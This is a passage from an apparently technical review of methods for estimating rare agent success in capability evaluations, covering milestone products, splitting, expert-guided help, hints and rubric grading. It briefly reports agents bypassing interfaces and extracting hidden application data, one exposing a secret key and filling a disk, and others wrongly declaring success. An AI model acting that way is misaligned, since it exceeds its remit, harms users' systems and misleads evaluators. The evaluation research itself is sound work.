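State checks don't show how the agent reached a state. It may have guessed a password or tried settings at random until one worked. If a lucky guess gets an agent past some step in 5% of runs, there is a 40% chance that this happens at least once in ten runs. Keeping only the best run, as Lohrasbi and colleagues did, makes luck more likely to affect the result.

Repeated runs help identify steps that depend on luck, because those steps will appear in only a few of the runs. The evaluator can also change passwords, file names and addresses between runs, and require a specific result that the agent is unlikely to reach by chance. But a lucky route still matters for risk if an attacker could retry just as easily.

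### Routes the evaluator did not foresee

A check for a particular intermediate state can miss the progress of an agent that takes another route. In one of Lohrasbi and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up trying to extract stored credentials, tried likely passwords against many accounts instead, and completed the objective. A check only for extracted credentials would have recorded a failure at that step. Checks on what the agent can do, such as log in as an administrator, are less likely to miss a new route than checks on how it got there. Trial runs with strong agents can reveal other routes, which the evaluator can add to the dependency graph.

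Whether an agent deserves credit for completing a task by an unexpected route depends on the ability under test. In 216 OSWorld 2.0 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Scores from these runs may overstate an agent's ability to use a graphical interface. In a hacking test, the same behaviour would be part of the skill the evaluator wants to detect.

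An agent can also cause damage that the goal state doesn't cover. One OSWorld 2.0 agent uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in one of its files. Another filled the computer's disk to finish an audio task. Checks for only the intended result would miss both problems, so the evaluator also needs to check things the agent should have left alone.

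## Estimating rare success from milestones

A progress score shows how far an agent got, but not its chance of finishing. If that chance is one in several hundred, an evaluator who makes a hundred complete runs will probably see no successes. The evaluator can instead test each stage of the task separately, where successes are common enough to count, and multiply the success rates.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this milestone method in 2024 as a fallback for dangerous-capability tests in which no complete run succeeds. Højmark and colleagues then compared its estimates with the results of complete runs.

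### Multiplying the stages

The evaluator lists the milestones, the intermediate states that a successful run has to reach, in order. Each stage gets its own set of runs, and each run starts as if the agent had already completed the earlier stages. The estimate is the product of the stage results:

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that an agent starting from milestone 1 reaches milestone 2, and Mₙ is the completed task.

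Take the vulnerable server again, with 100 runs for each stage. Suppose that 30 runs find the service, 20 of the next 100 recover the password, 40 of the next 100 log in and 5 of the last 100 reach the hidden string. The estimate is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.12%, or about one success in 830 complete runs. Its approximate error depends on the success rate pᵢ and the number of runs nᵢ at each stage:

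(standard error / estimate)² ≈ sum over stages of (1 − pᵢ) / (pᵢ × nᵢ)

For the server, the standard error is about half the estimate. The last stage accounts for about 70% of the sum, so extra runs help most there.

If every run fails at one stage, the product of the stage success rates is zero, but the evaluator can still set an upper limit on the success rate for the whole task. If all 100 runs had failed at the last stage, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3% for that stage and about 0.07% for the whole task, ignoring uncertainty in the other stages. By the same rule, 400 failed runs of the complete task would give a limit of 0.75%.

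Each stage's success rate has to be conditional on the earlier stages because errors tend to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Multiplying the steps' overall success rates ignores this clustering. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting inaccuracy depends on how strongly step errors correlate, and that such correlations occur in real agent runs.

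Conditional rates also show where an agent fails. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent weakness at reusing what it had gained earlier in a task came from runs that never gained anything to reuse.

### How much precision milestones add

If an agent passes each of a task's two stages one time in 20, it completes the task one time in 400. An evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no success. About five runs get past the first stage, and only those five give information about the second. Running each stage separately 100 times gives the evaluator as much information about the second stage as about the first. The variance of the estimated success rate is then about 9.5 times lower, and its standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

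Højmark and colleagues prove that multiplying stage results never raises the variance when each stage gets as many runs as the whole task would have had. The first few milestones reduce the error most. For the same 1-in-400 task, the standard error is about 200% of the true rate with complete runs, 62% with two equally hard milestones, 37% with four, 30% with eight and 27% with sixteen.

These figures hold if 100 runs of each half of a task use as much compute as 100 complete runs. If complete runs stop as soon as they fail, the same compute covers about 190 of them, and the ratio of 9.5 falls to about five.

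They also assume that every starting state is equally likely to lead to success. In the example, the second-stage runs would start from the work of only about five successful first-stage runs. Suppose half of such states lead to success 10% of the time and the other half never do. The random draw of five states would then add about as much variance to the second-stage rate as the randomness in the 100 runs.

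### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that required running Python code, using a terminal or solving logic and mathematics problems. They adapted several of the tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They chose tasks in which each subtask depends on the one before, which should favour the method. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four.

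The agent had to submit its result at each milestone, and a complete run could use at most 30 messages. The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs of each stage. Each run of a later stage continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous stage, and could use only as many messages as that run had remaining.

They scored the complete runs in two ways. Under strict scoring, a run succeeded only if it submitted every milestone correctly and in order. Under outcome scoring, only the final answer counted.

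| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones | Upper end of interval | Complete runs, strict scoring | Complete runs, outcome scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
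| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict scoring, the estimates fitted well. They averaged 44% against a measured 46%, and only the agent script's success rate fell outside its interval. Under outcome scoring, all ten estimates were too low. The measured average was 58%, and seven of the ten measured rates fell outside their intervals. The scavenger hunt's estimate was 39%, but its measured rate was 79%.

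Two of the seven misses, on marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, were smaller than two points. Sampling error could explain them, since a success rate measured in 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. It can't explain the gap of more than 30 points on the scavenger hunt.

The test provides little evidence about rare success, because nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%. Complete runs and stage runs also used the same prompt, so the agent had instructions on when to submit intermediate results even in complete runs. Without those instructions, an agent might depart further from the expected route, which might make the estimates less accurate.

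### Why the estimates were too low

The product covers only runs that pass every milestone in order. The true success rate also includes every other way of finishing:

P(success) = P(success through all milestones in order) + P(success in any other way)

The steps of some tasks can be done in a different order. One of DeepMind's own tasks, building a small web product, required the agent to sign up for a data service before installing the web framework Flask, although either order would have worked. An agent fixing several bugs can usually start with any of them.

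Agents also find approaches that the evaluator didn't expect. In one mathematics problem, the evaluator assumed a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour and so never produced the expected intermediate value. Sometimes an agent completes a milestone but doesn't submit the result, or submits it in the wrong format. An agent may also recover from a wrong intermediate answer, but a stage run that submits one counts as a failure.

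Agents can skip other milestones with some luck. One task had a subtask with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess correctly one time in 12. Suppose an agent passes the earlier milestones 10% of the time and then always gets this subtask right. The product is 10%, but guessing raises the true success rate to 17.5%. For a weaker agent that passes the earlier milestones 1% of the time, the product is 1% and the true rate is about 9%. The method can therefore be least accurate for the models that evaluators of rare success care about most.

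Letting runs continue after they miss a milestone would catch some successes by other routes, but not the rare ones. In the 1-in-400 example, about 95 of the 100 first-stage runs miss the first milestone. Even if all 95 go on to fail, other routes could still succeed up to about 3% of the time, twelve times the product. Milestones give a precise estimate for one route, but the upper limit on the success rate of all other routes is no tighter than ordinary complete runs would give.

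The method works best when a task's steps have only one sensible order. One of DeepMind's tasks was to download wallet software, create a Bitcoin wallet and generate an address, which an agent probably couldn't do in another order. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a disk-moving puzzle with the strategy fixed in the prompt. The researchers know the right move at every step and the state before it, so they can estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of steps. Open-ended tasks such as writing a website or breaking into a network rarely have this structure.

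### Where each stage starts

The agent script task, in which the agent modifies a program twice, shows how much the starting state matters. Only seven of the 100 first-stage runs passed, all with poor-quality code, and continuing from that code gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers restarted the second stage from a reference solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. These estimates imply that the agent passed the second stage about 1% of the time from its own code and more than half the time from the reference solution.

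Under strict scoring, 1 of 100 runs succeeded. This 1% rate lies between the two estimates, but its exact 95% interval (0.03% to 5.4%) includes both, so this task can't show which starting state gives the better estimate. In other early trials, reference solutions biased the estimates upwards in some cases and downwards in others.

Clean starting states can make an agent look much better than it is. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents averaged 58.9% accuracy per bug when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on milestones attempted separately, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. These results show how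 much can go wrong between clean checkpoints, but they don't directly test the milestone product because nobody multiplied the separate scores along each chain.

Peng and colleagues propose reporting the gap between the product and the measured rate as a "horizon residual":

residual = ln(success rate predicted from stages / success rate in complete runs)

In their example, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, so its predicted success rate for all four is 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of real runs, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41. For the scavenger hunt, the same formula gives ln(0.392 / 0.79) = −0.70, because the agent did better than predicted from the stages. The stages may describe the task poorly even when the residual is near zero, because unexpected routes and unrealistically clean starting states push it in opposite directions and can cancel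 out. The residual is also undefined when no complete run succeeds.

Reference solutions cause another problem when a task has several good solutions. An agent may solve the first stage in a way that doesn't fit the reference state for the next, for example by storing data in a different format. Multiplying the two stages' success rates then combines stages that could never occur in the same run.

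Averaging stage success rates across tasks before multiplying them introduces a further error. If one task has stage rates of 90% and 10% and another has 10% and 90%, the product is 9% for each task, but both stages average 50%, which gives a product of 25%. Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying within each task first, then averaging.

### Subset simulation and splitting

Engineers have long used similar calculations to estimate how often structures fail. Subset simulation, introduced by Au and Beck in 2001, treats a rare failure as the last of several nested events, such as a bridge swaying by more than 10, 20 and then 30 centimetres. A program simulates many cases and keeps the 10% with the most sway. It then makes small random changes to these cases, rejecting any that take the sway below the current threshold. Each repetition multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. Højmark and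 colleagues describe the milestone method as a close relative that instead takes its starting states from a reference solution or from earlier successful runs.

Splitting methods are even closer to what an evaluator does with agents, because they copy partly finished runs. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) uses one to price financial contracts that rarely pay out. The program repeatedly discards the simulation that has made the least progress and replaces it with a copy of a better one, starting from the moment the better one passed the discarded one's best level. The copy then continues with new random draws. The levels in this method come from the simulations, whereas the milestone method sets them in advance, much like what *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) calls fixed-level splitting. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026)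 notes that the choice of levels strongly affects efficiency.

Splitting requires a system that can restart from an intermediate state with fresh randomness, according to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026). For an agent, the evaluator has to copy the files, running programs and accounts along with the conversation. The evaluator can't restore an outside website to an earlier state, and a closed model may lose its encrypted reasoning when another account resumes the run.

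The program also needs a score that ranks unfinished runs by how close they are to success. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ideal score is the probability of succeeding from the current state. At the start of a run, that probability is the success rate the evaluator is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict it requires successes, which the evaluator lacks. In practice, the score would have to come from the state of the environment, and a misleading score would fill the sample with copies of runs that look advanced but can't finish.

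### Rare-event sampling on language models

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation through an API to estimate how often a random prompt makes a closed model generate at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they sent 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens. They varied those prompts to make a new set of 1,000 and repeated the process, which raised the threshold to 1,719 tokens and then 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 requests. Ordinary sampling with the same number of requests would have produced about one response that long.

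In four set-ups where Eshra and colleagues could also sample directly, the average of five estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. The prompts came from an artificial procedure based on a small open-weight model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The method also depends on response length, which increases gradually, while many capability tests have only pass or fail results.

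Other researchers have studied rare outputs from a fixed prompt, which is closer to estimating an agent's success rate on a fixed task. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a generated text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result according to a score. They used this method to estimate how often a very small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. Yang and colleagues report that the method found no events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

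Their own method changes a copy of the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, then corrects for the change by importance sampling. For events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with events such as the appearance of particular tokens. It requires the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model. None of these experiments estimated an agent's chance of completing a long task.

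Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to the internal activations of transformers with one to four layers. They found that the best estimator depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Their method usually beat the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. Evaluators looking for early warning usually have reason to penalize underestimates more, since an underestimate can leave a dangerous ability unnoticed. The milestone product underestimates the chance of success whenever an agent can finish without passing every milestone.

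## Measuring how much help a model needs

Distance to solution is the least help a model needs to succeed at a task it fails on its own. It is useful when every run fails at the same stage, because the milestone method then can't distinguish between runs. The evaluator helps the model past the obstacle and measures how much help it needed. One model may need less help than another even if both fail every unaided run.

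The evaluator needs a unit of help. Phuong and colleagues, who proposed the milestone method, measured help by having an expert choose between the model's samples. If the model still failed, they used the probability it assigned to a known solution. Other researchers have since counted useful samples, or given models hints and partly finished work.

### The likelihood of a reference solution

A model that already assigns a high probability to a correct solution should need little help to write it. As with any known answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the reference solution's tokens, but leaves out the output of earlier commands because the model doesn't have to predict it. If a solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. That is about 30 bits, where each bit halves the probability.

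The product of the token probabilities is the probability of only one of the texts that would work, so it is a lower bound on the success rate and may be too low by many orders of magnitude. It also depends heavily on length, since doubling the solution to 400 tokens squares the probability. To compute it, evaluators need the model's token probabilities for text they supply, which most leading closed models don't provide.

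The likelihood may still rank models. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten base models, which had not yet been trained to act as agents. They replayed successful runs by stronger agents and reran the software tests after each code change to find the decisive step, the first action that made the tests pass. They then measured how many bits each base model needed per byte of that action, given everything before it. The resulting ranking closely matched the models' ranking by programming score after further training, with a rank correlation of 0.964, where 1 means identical order. Scoring every step instead gave 0.915. Dividing by length removes the penalty on long solutions, but the result is no longer a bound on the success rate.

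The likelihood ranked models much less accurately when they were nearly equal in ability. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven that solved 1.7% to 3.0% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They measured agreement with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical order and 0 for chance. Ranking by the likelihood of reference solutions scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. Other AI models had written those solutions, so the likelihood may partly have measured how similar a model's style was to theirs.

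### Expert best-of-N

In expert best-of-N, the model proposes its own actions and a human expert steers it. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N candidate messages and sorts them from most to least probable. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress, and the agent continues from there. Choosing the candidate at rank i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits:

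| Rank chosen | Cost in bits | Factor in the estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1/110 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1/272 |

The formula comes from information theory, in which identifying an item with prior probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The method gives rank i a prior probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), and these priors sum to 1 over all ranks. The estimated success rate is 2 raised to the power of minus the total number of bits. If the expert picks ranks 1, 3, 1 and 2 during an attack on the vulnerable server, the total is 8.2 bits and the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or about 0.35%.

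### Why bits do not convert to a success rate

Even the first choice counts as one bit. An agent that gets all ten trivial steps right therefore accumulates 10 bits, which implies a success rate of 1 in 1,024.

Højmark and colleagues use this to prove that no formula can convert the bits into a success rate. Suppose an easy task has a low bit count and a hard task has a high one. Adding enough trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", makes the bit counts match. The easy task is still easy, so the two tasks have the same number of bits but very different success rates. They think a different prior might reduce the problem but would not remove it.

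Their other explanation treats the method as importance sampling, with the expert's choices replacing a hinted model. At a step where nearly every message makes progress, the weight that corrects for the expert's help should be close to 1, but best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2.

The error is worst on easy steps. Suppose the samples come in random order, with no limit on their number, and a share s of them makes progress. The average weight is then 0.96% when s is 1%, 8.3% when s is 10%, 31% when s is 50%, and 50% when s is 100%. The method would be nearly right on hard steps but would lose up to half of the estimate on each easy one. Agents take many easy steps, so these losses multiply.

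### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same team also tried the Expert Completion Ratio, which replaces the rank with a count. The expert reads all the samples at a step, records the share that would make progress, and picks the best one to continue from. The estimate is roughly the product of the shares. If 9, 3, 10 and 2 out of ten samples would make progress at four steps, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 5.4%. A trivial step has a share of 1, so it doesn't lower the estimate.

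The team ran both methods on the ten tasks it had used to test milestones, with three expert-guided runs per task. The second column below gives the success rate of complete runs under outcome scoring.

| Task | Complete runs | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
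| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

Best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, with an average estimate of 3% against a true average of 58%. The agent completed the last task, which only involves doubling numbers, 96% of the time, but the best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. The task has eight milestones, and using the first choice at each gives an estimate of 1/256. Best-of-N also didn't order the tasks by difficulty. Its rank correlation with the measured success rates, calculated from the table, is 0.06.

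The Expert Completion Ratio did much better, with an average of 41% and a rank correlation of 0.77. Its estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks, and they were off by 67 points on freon volume and 42 on the scavenger hunt. On the agent script, the only task where success was rare, both methods estimated 0.8% when the true rate was about 3%.

The ratio relies on two doubtful assumptions. It treats every message the expert rejects as a permanent failure, although agents often recover from a bad step, and this makes the estimate too low. It also assumes that the agent would be as likely to succeed after any other useful message as after the expert's favourite, which can make the estimate too high. Ten samples per step also can't record a share of useful messages between 0 and 10%. If the model gets a step right 1% of the time, the samples will usually include no useful message,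 and the guided run stops there.

### What depends on the expert

Both methods rely on someone's judgement about which messages make progress, and small differences in judgement compound. Suppose one expert accepts the second candidate at each of five steps and another waits for the fourth. The first expert's choices imply a success rate of 1 in 7,776, and the second's imply 1 in 3.2 million. An expert may also reject the start of a good route because it is unfamiliar. A second evaluator would therefore struggle to reproduce the result. Best-of-N as proposed also gives a single number with no confidence interval.

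Reading the messages also takes a lot of expert time. Højmark and colleagues sampled 16 messages per step, so three runs of 20 steps would produce 960 messages for one task. With best-of-N, the expert can stop at the first useful message, while the Expert Completion Ratio requires the expert to judge every message. Few people would be qualified to do this for a task in weapons development.

Bit counts could still rank models on a single task. If the same expert guides two models with the same scaffold and number of samples, and the count is 40 bits for one and 20 for the other, the second model probably needed less help. The extra bit per trivial step matters less here because it raises both counts, though it adds more for a model that splits its work into more messages. The ten-task experiment didn't test such comparisons, because it used only one model per task. An evaluator could check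 them by having two experts guide each model without knowing which model it is.

### Letting the model set the price

Bits of help give a valid bound on the success rate if they are calculated from the model's own probabilities. In *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026), a model works towards a target by asking multiple-choice questions and giving a probability for each possible answer. A guide that knows the target picks an answer, which counts as −log₂ p bits of help, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. An answer the model thought 99% likely counts as 0.014 bits, so ten such answers add up to 0.14 bits and imply a 90% success rate. Counting each answer as one full bit would imply a rate of 1 in 1,024.

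If a system needs K bits of guidance per run on average, it provably succeeds without guidance at least 2^(−K) of the time. In unguided runs, the system answers each question at random according to its own odds, so it sometimes picks the same answers as the guide. The bound includes a penalty for any chance that the judge rejects the final result, and it requires no token probabilities.

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could arrive at the main ideas of 87 recent deep-learning papers. An AI model served as the guide, which avoids the cost of a human expert, and another model judged whether the final idea matched the paper's. Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of help per paper, compared with 102.4 for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and 55.8 for a mixture of three leading closed models.

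A result of 69.9 bits implies only that the success rate is at least 1 in 10²¹, which is not a useful estimate. Wen and colleagues treat the number of bits as a measure of ability and warn against reading it as a threshold models must reach before they can produce good ideas on their own. The method needs a known target and a model that gives sensible odds, and they did not test it on dangerous tasks.

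### Hints in a fixed order

An evaluator can also write hints in advance. Each model attempts the task with no hint, then with a small one, then with larger ones. The model's score is the first hint level at which it succeeds, say, half the time. Experts are needed only to write the hints, and other evaluators can repeat the test through any API.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, tested six agents this way on 110 vulnerabilities in web applications and on eight simulated company networks.

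| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific weaknesses and other hints |
| GPT-5.5 at level 0 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 at level 2 | 33.0% | 46.3% |

The levels also show where agents get stuck. On web applications, most agents improved a lot when told which pages were vulnerable, by as much as 22 points, and less when told the type of vulnerability, so finding the vulnerable page was a major obstacle. On company networks, several agents gained little from the map and more from being told the specific weaknesses. The levels also matter for misuse, because a person who already knows of a weak page could tell the model about it.

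Hints can reveal ability in models that otherwise score about zero. *BountyBench* (2025) tests agents on real software vulnerabilities. Without information about the flaw, only two of eight agents had a detection rate clearly above zero. When the agents received the flaw's category and the title of the original bug report, every agent's median rate was above zero.

A large hint leaves no intermediate levels for placing a slightly better model. *Memphis* (2026) simulates a project in which an agent buys parts and has lamps assembled. One hint, which covers where to buy parts and who can wire them, raised one agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial.

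More help doesn't always bring a model closer to a correct result. In one task from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent's checkpoint score was 0.31 without hints, 0.62 when it received the right data and 0.85 when it received the right algorithm instead. But with the algorithm it used its own wrong data, so its answer was still wrong. *CyberGym* found that agents built on GPT-4.1 gave up or wrongly declared success slightly more often when they were given more information.

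Evaluators also need to know how much results vary when the hints stay the same. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) removed the hints from 40 puzzles, which lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15.0. On 215 other puzzles with identical prompts in both runs, accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles changed from right to wrong and 9 to 13 from wrong to right. The two models' drops differ by 4.5 points, or about two of the 40 puzzles, which could easily be chance.

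### Revealing part of a solution

Written hints increase help in uneven steps, but an evaluator can reveal any fraction of a reference solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues remove the final answer so the model can't copy it, then either show the model the first part of the solution or hide a random share of its words. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount revealed, even for models that scored near zero without help, and stronger models generally scored higher at each level.

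They then fitted one curve to the results of a whole model family:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of a model's size or training compute, H is the share of the solution revealed, and the fit sets the three β values. The full version adds a lowest and a highest accuracy. The formula treats more help as interchangeable with a larger model, so the hinted results of small models can predict the unhinted score of a large one. A curve fitted only to the unhinted scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The forecast that included hinted results was off by 3 points. Across all forecasts, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

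These headline results exclude families in which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict success for models that never succeed. The method also requires a verified solution to every problem, and the researchers did not test it on agents or dangerous capabilities.

Hints also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare models. One hinted attempt per problem ranked the seven nearly equal models about as well as five unhinted attempts on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. On AIME, the ranking was most accurate with 70% of the solution revealed and much less accurate with all of it, while on Humanity's Last Exam it kept improving up to 100%. Van Adrichem and colleagues avoid choosing a single hint level by mixing levels across problems.

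A model also has to be able to use the help. The smaller models in one family solved at most 12% of school mathematics problems even when given the whole solution except the answer.

### Starting from partly finished work

For an agent, the equivalent of revealing part of a solution is to replay part of a successful run and let the model finish the task. Yu and colleagues did this with their ten base models, starting each one just before the decisive step and allowing 16 attempts. Any edit that passed the tests counted as a success, even if it differed from the recorded action. The share of tasks solved at least once had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the models' later programming scores. The likelihood of the recorded action had a rank correlation of 0.964, but on a different set of runs, and ten models are too few to show that one method is better.

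Starting a model just before the decisive step tests only the end of the task. The model might do well there but never reach that point by itself. An evaluator can move the start further back and record how much of the run the model must be given to succeed.

The result also depends on which model did the earlier work. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) gave two versions of an agent exact copies of 115 intermediate states. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, completed the task from 95.7% of them, and the version trained only on examples did so from 56.5%. The weaker version completed the task from 58.6% of the states that the stronger one had produced, but from only 43.8% of its own. As with milestones, the evaluator should be wary of clean starting states, give every model the same ones, and test each model from states it reached itself.

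## Scores from human and AI graders

A simple program can't judge the quality of a research paper or check whether the argument in a written proof holds, so a person or an AI model has to read the work and score it on a scale. The score can rise while the work is still below the required standard. Grading needs only the finished output, but the score depends on the grader's mistakes as well as on the ability of the model being tested.

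### Ways to turn judgement into a number

The simplest method is to give one overall rating. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts mark models' proofs from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their guideline gives 7 for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong proof with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. An overall rating is quick to read but hard to interpret. DeepSeek R1 earned 8 of 210 points (3.8%) on 30 hard problems. It could have earned them with one complete proof and one extra point, or with eight failed proofs that each had a useful step.

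In pairwise comparison, graders compare a model's output with a reference output instead of rating it on a scale. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave professionals a work request and two or more unlabelled responses to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The score is the share of a model's outputs that graders rank as at least as good as a human expert's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on 220 tasks. A weak model would lose every comparison and score zero, so for early warning the reference should be closer to the model's own level, such as its predecessor's output.

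Graders can also score a trajectory step by step. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI grader decides whether a model's reasoning meets each requirement on a list and which step is responsible. On 664 requirements from 100 trajectories, the grader agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time about whether the model had met the requirement. When both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time.

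### A rubric from its items to its total

A rubric splits one large judgement into many small ones and gives each a weight. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors and structured as a tree. A submission passes or fails each item at the ends of the branches. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these items in total, each small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes.

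Items and branches have weights relative to their neighbours, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Here is a small imaginary rubric of this kind, with equal weights inside each branch:

| Branch | Weight | Items passed | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data prepared | 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Method written | 3 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Experiments run | 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
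| Results match the paper | 4 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

total = (1 × 100% + 3 × 75% + 2 × 50% + 4 × 0%) / 10 = 42.5%

The agent passed six of the ten items, so it would have scored 60% if every item had equal weight. Real rubrics are much more lopsided. In the rubric for one reinforcement learning paper, 306 of the 437 items concern writing code, and only seven concern whether the results match. With equal weights, those seven would count for 1.6% of the score.

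The weights reflect importance, not difficulty, so a submission can score high and still miss the hard part, as with software tests. The table gives scores for each kind of item. Its last row gives the AI grader's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. Random marking had an F1 score of 0.49.

| | Writing the code | Running it | Matching the results | Total |
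|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| Best of three human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |
| AI grader's F1 score | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Starace and colleagues used an AI grader, which cost about $66 per submission, because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one. The grader was least accurate on code writing, which accounted for nearly all of Claude's 21.0% score. The models they tested are now old.

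### When the parts and the whole disagree

A weighted average assumes that good parts add up to good work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption failed. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper, which an author of the original then reviewed.

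With only logistical help, the agents reviewed the literature, debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The reviewers rejected both.

| | Paper on model personas | Paper on detecting shifts in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
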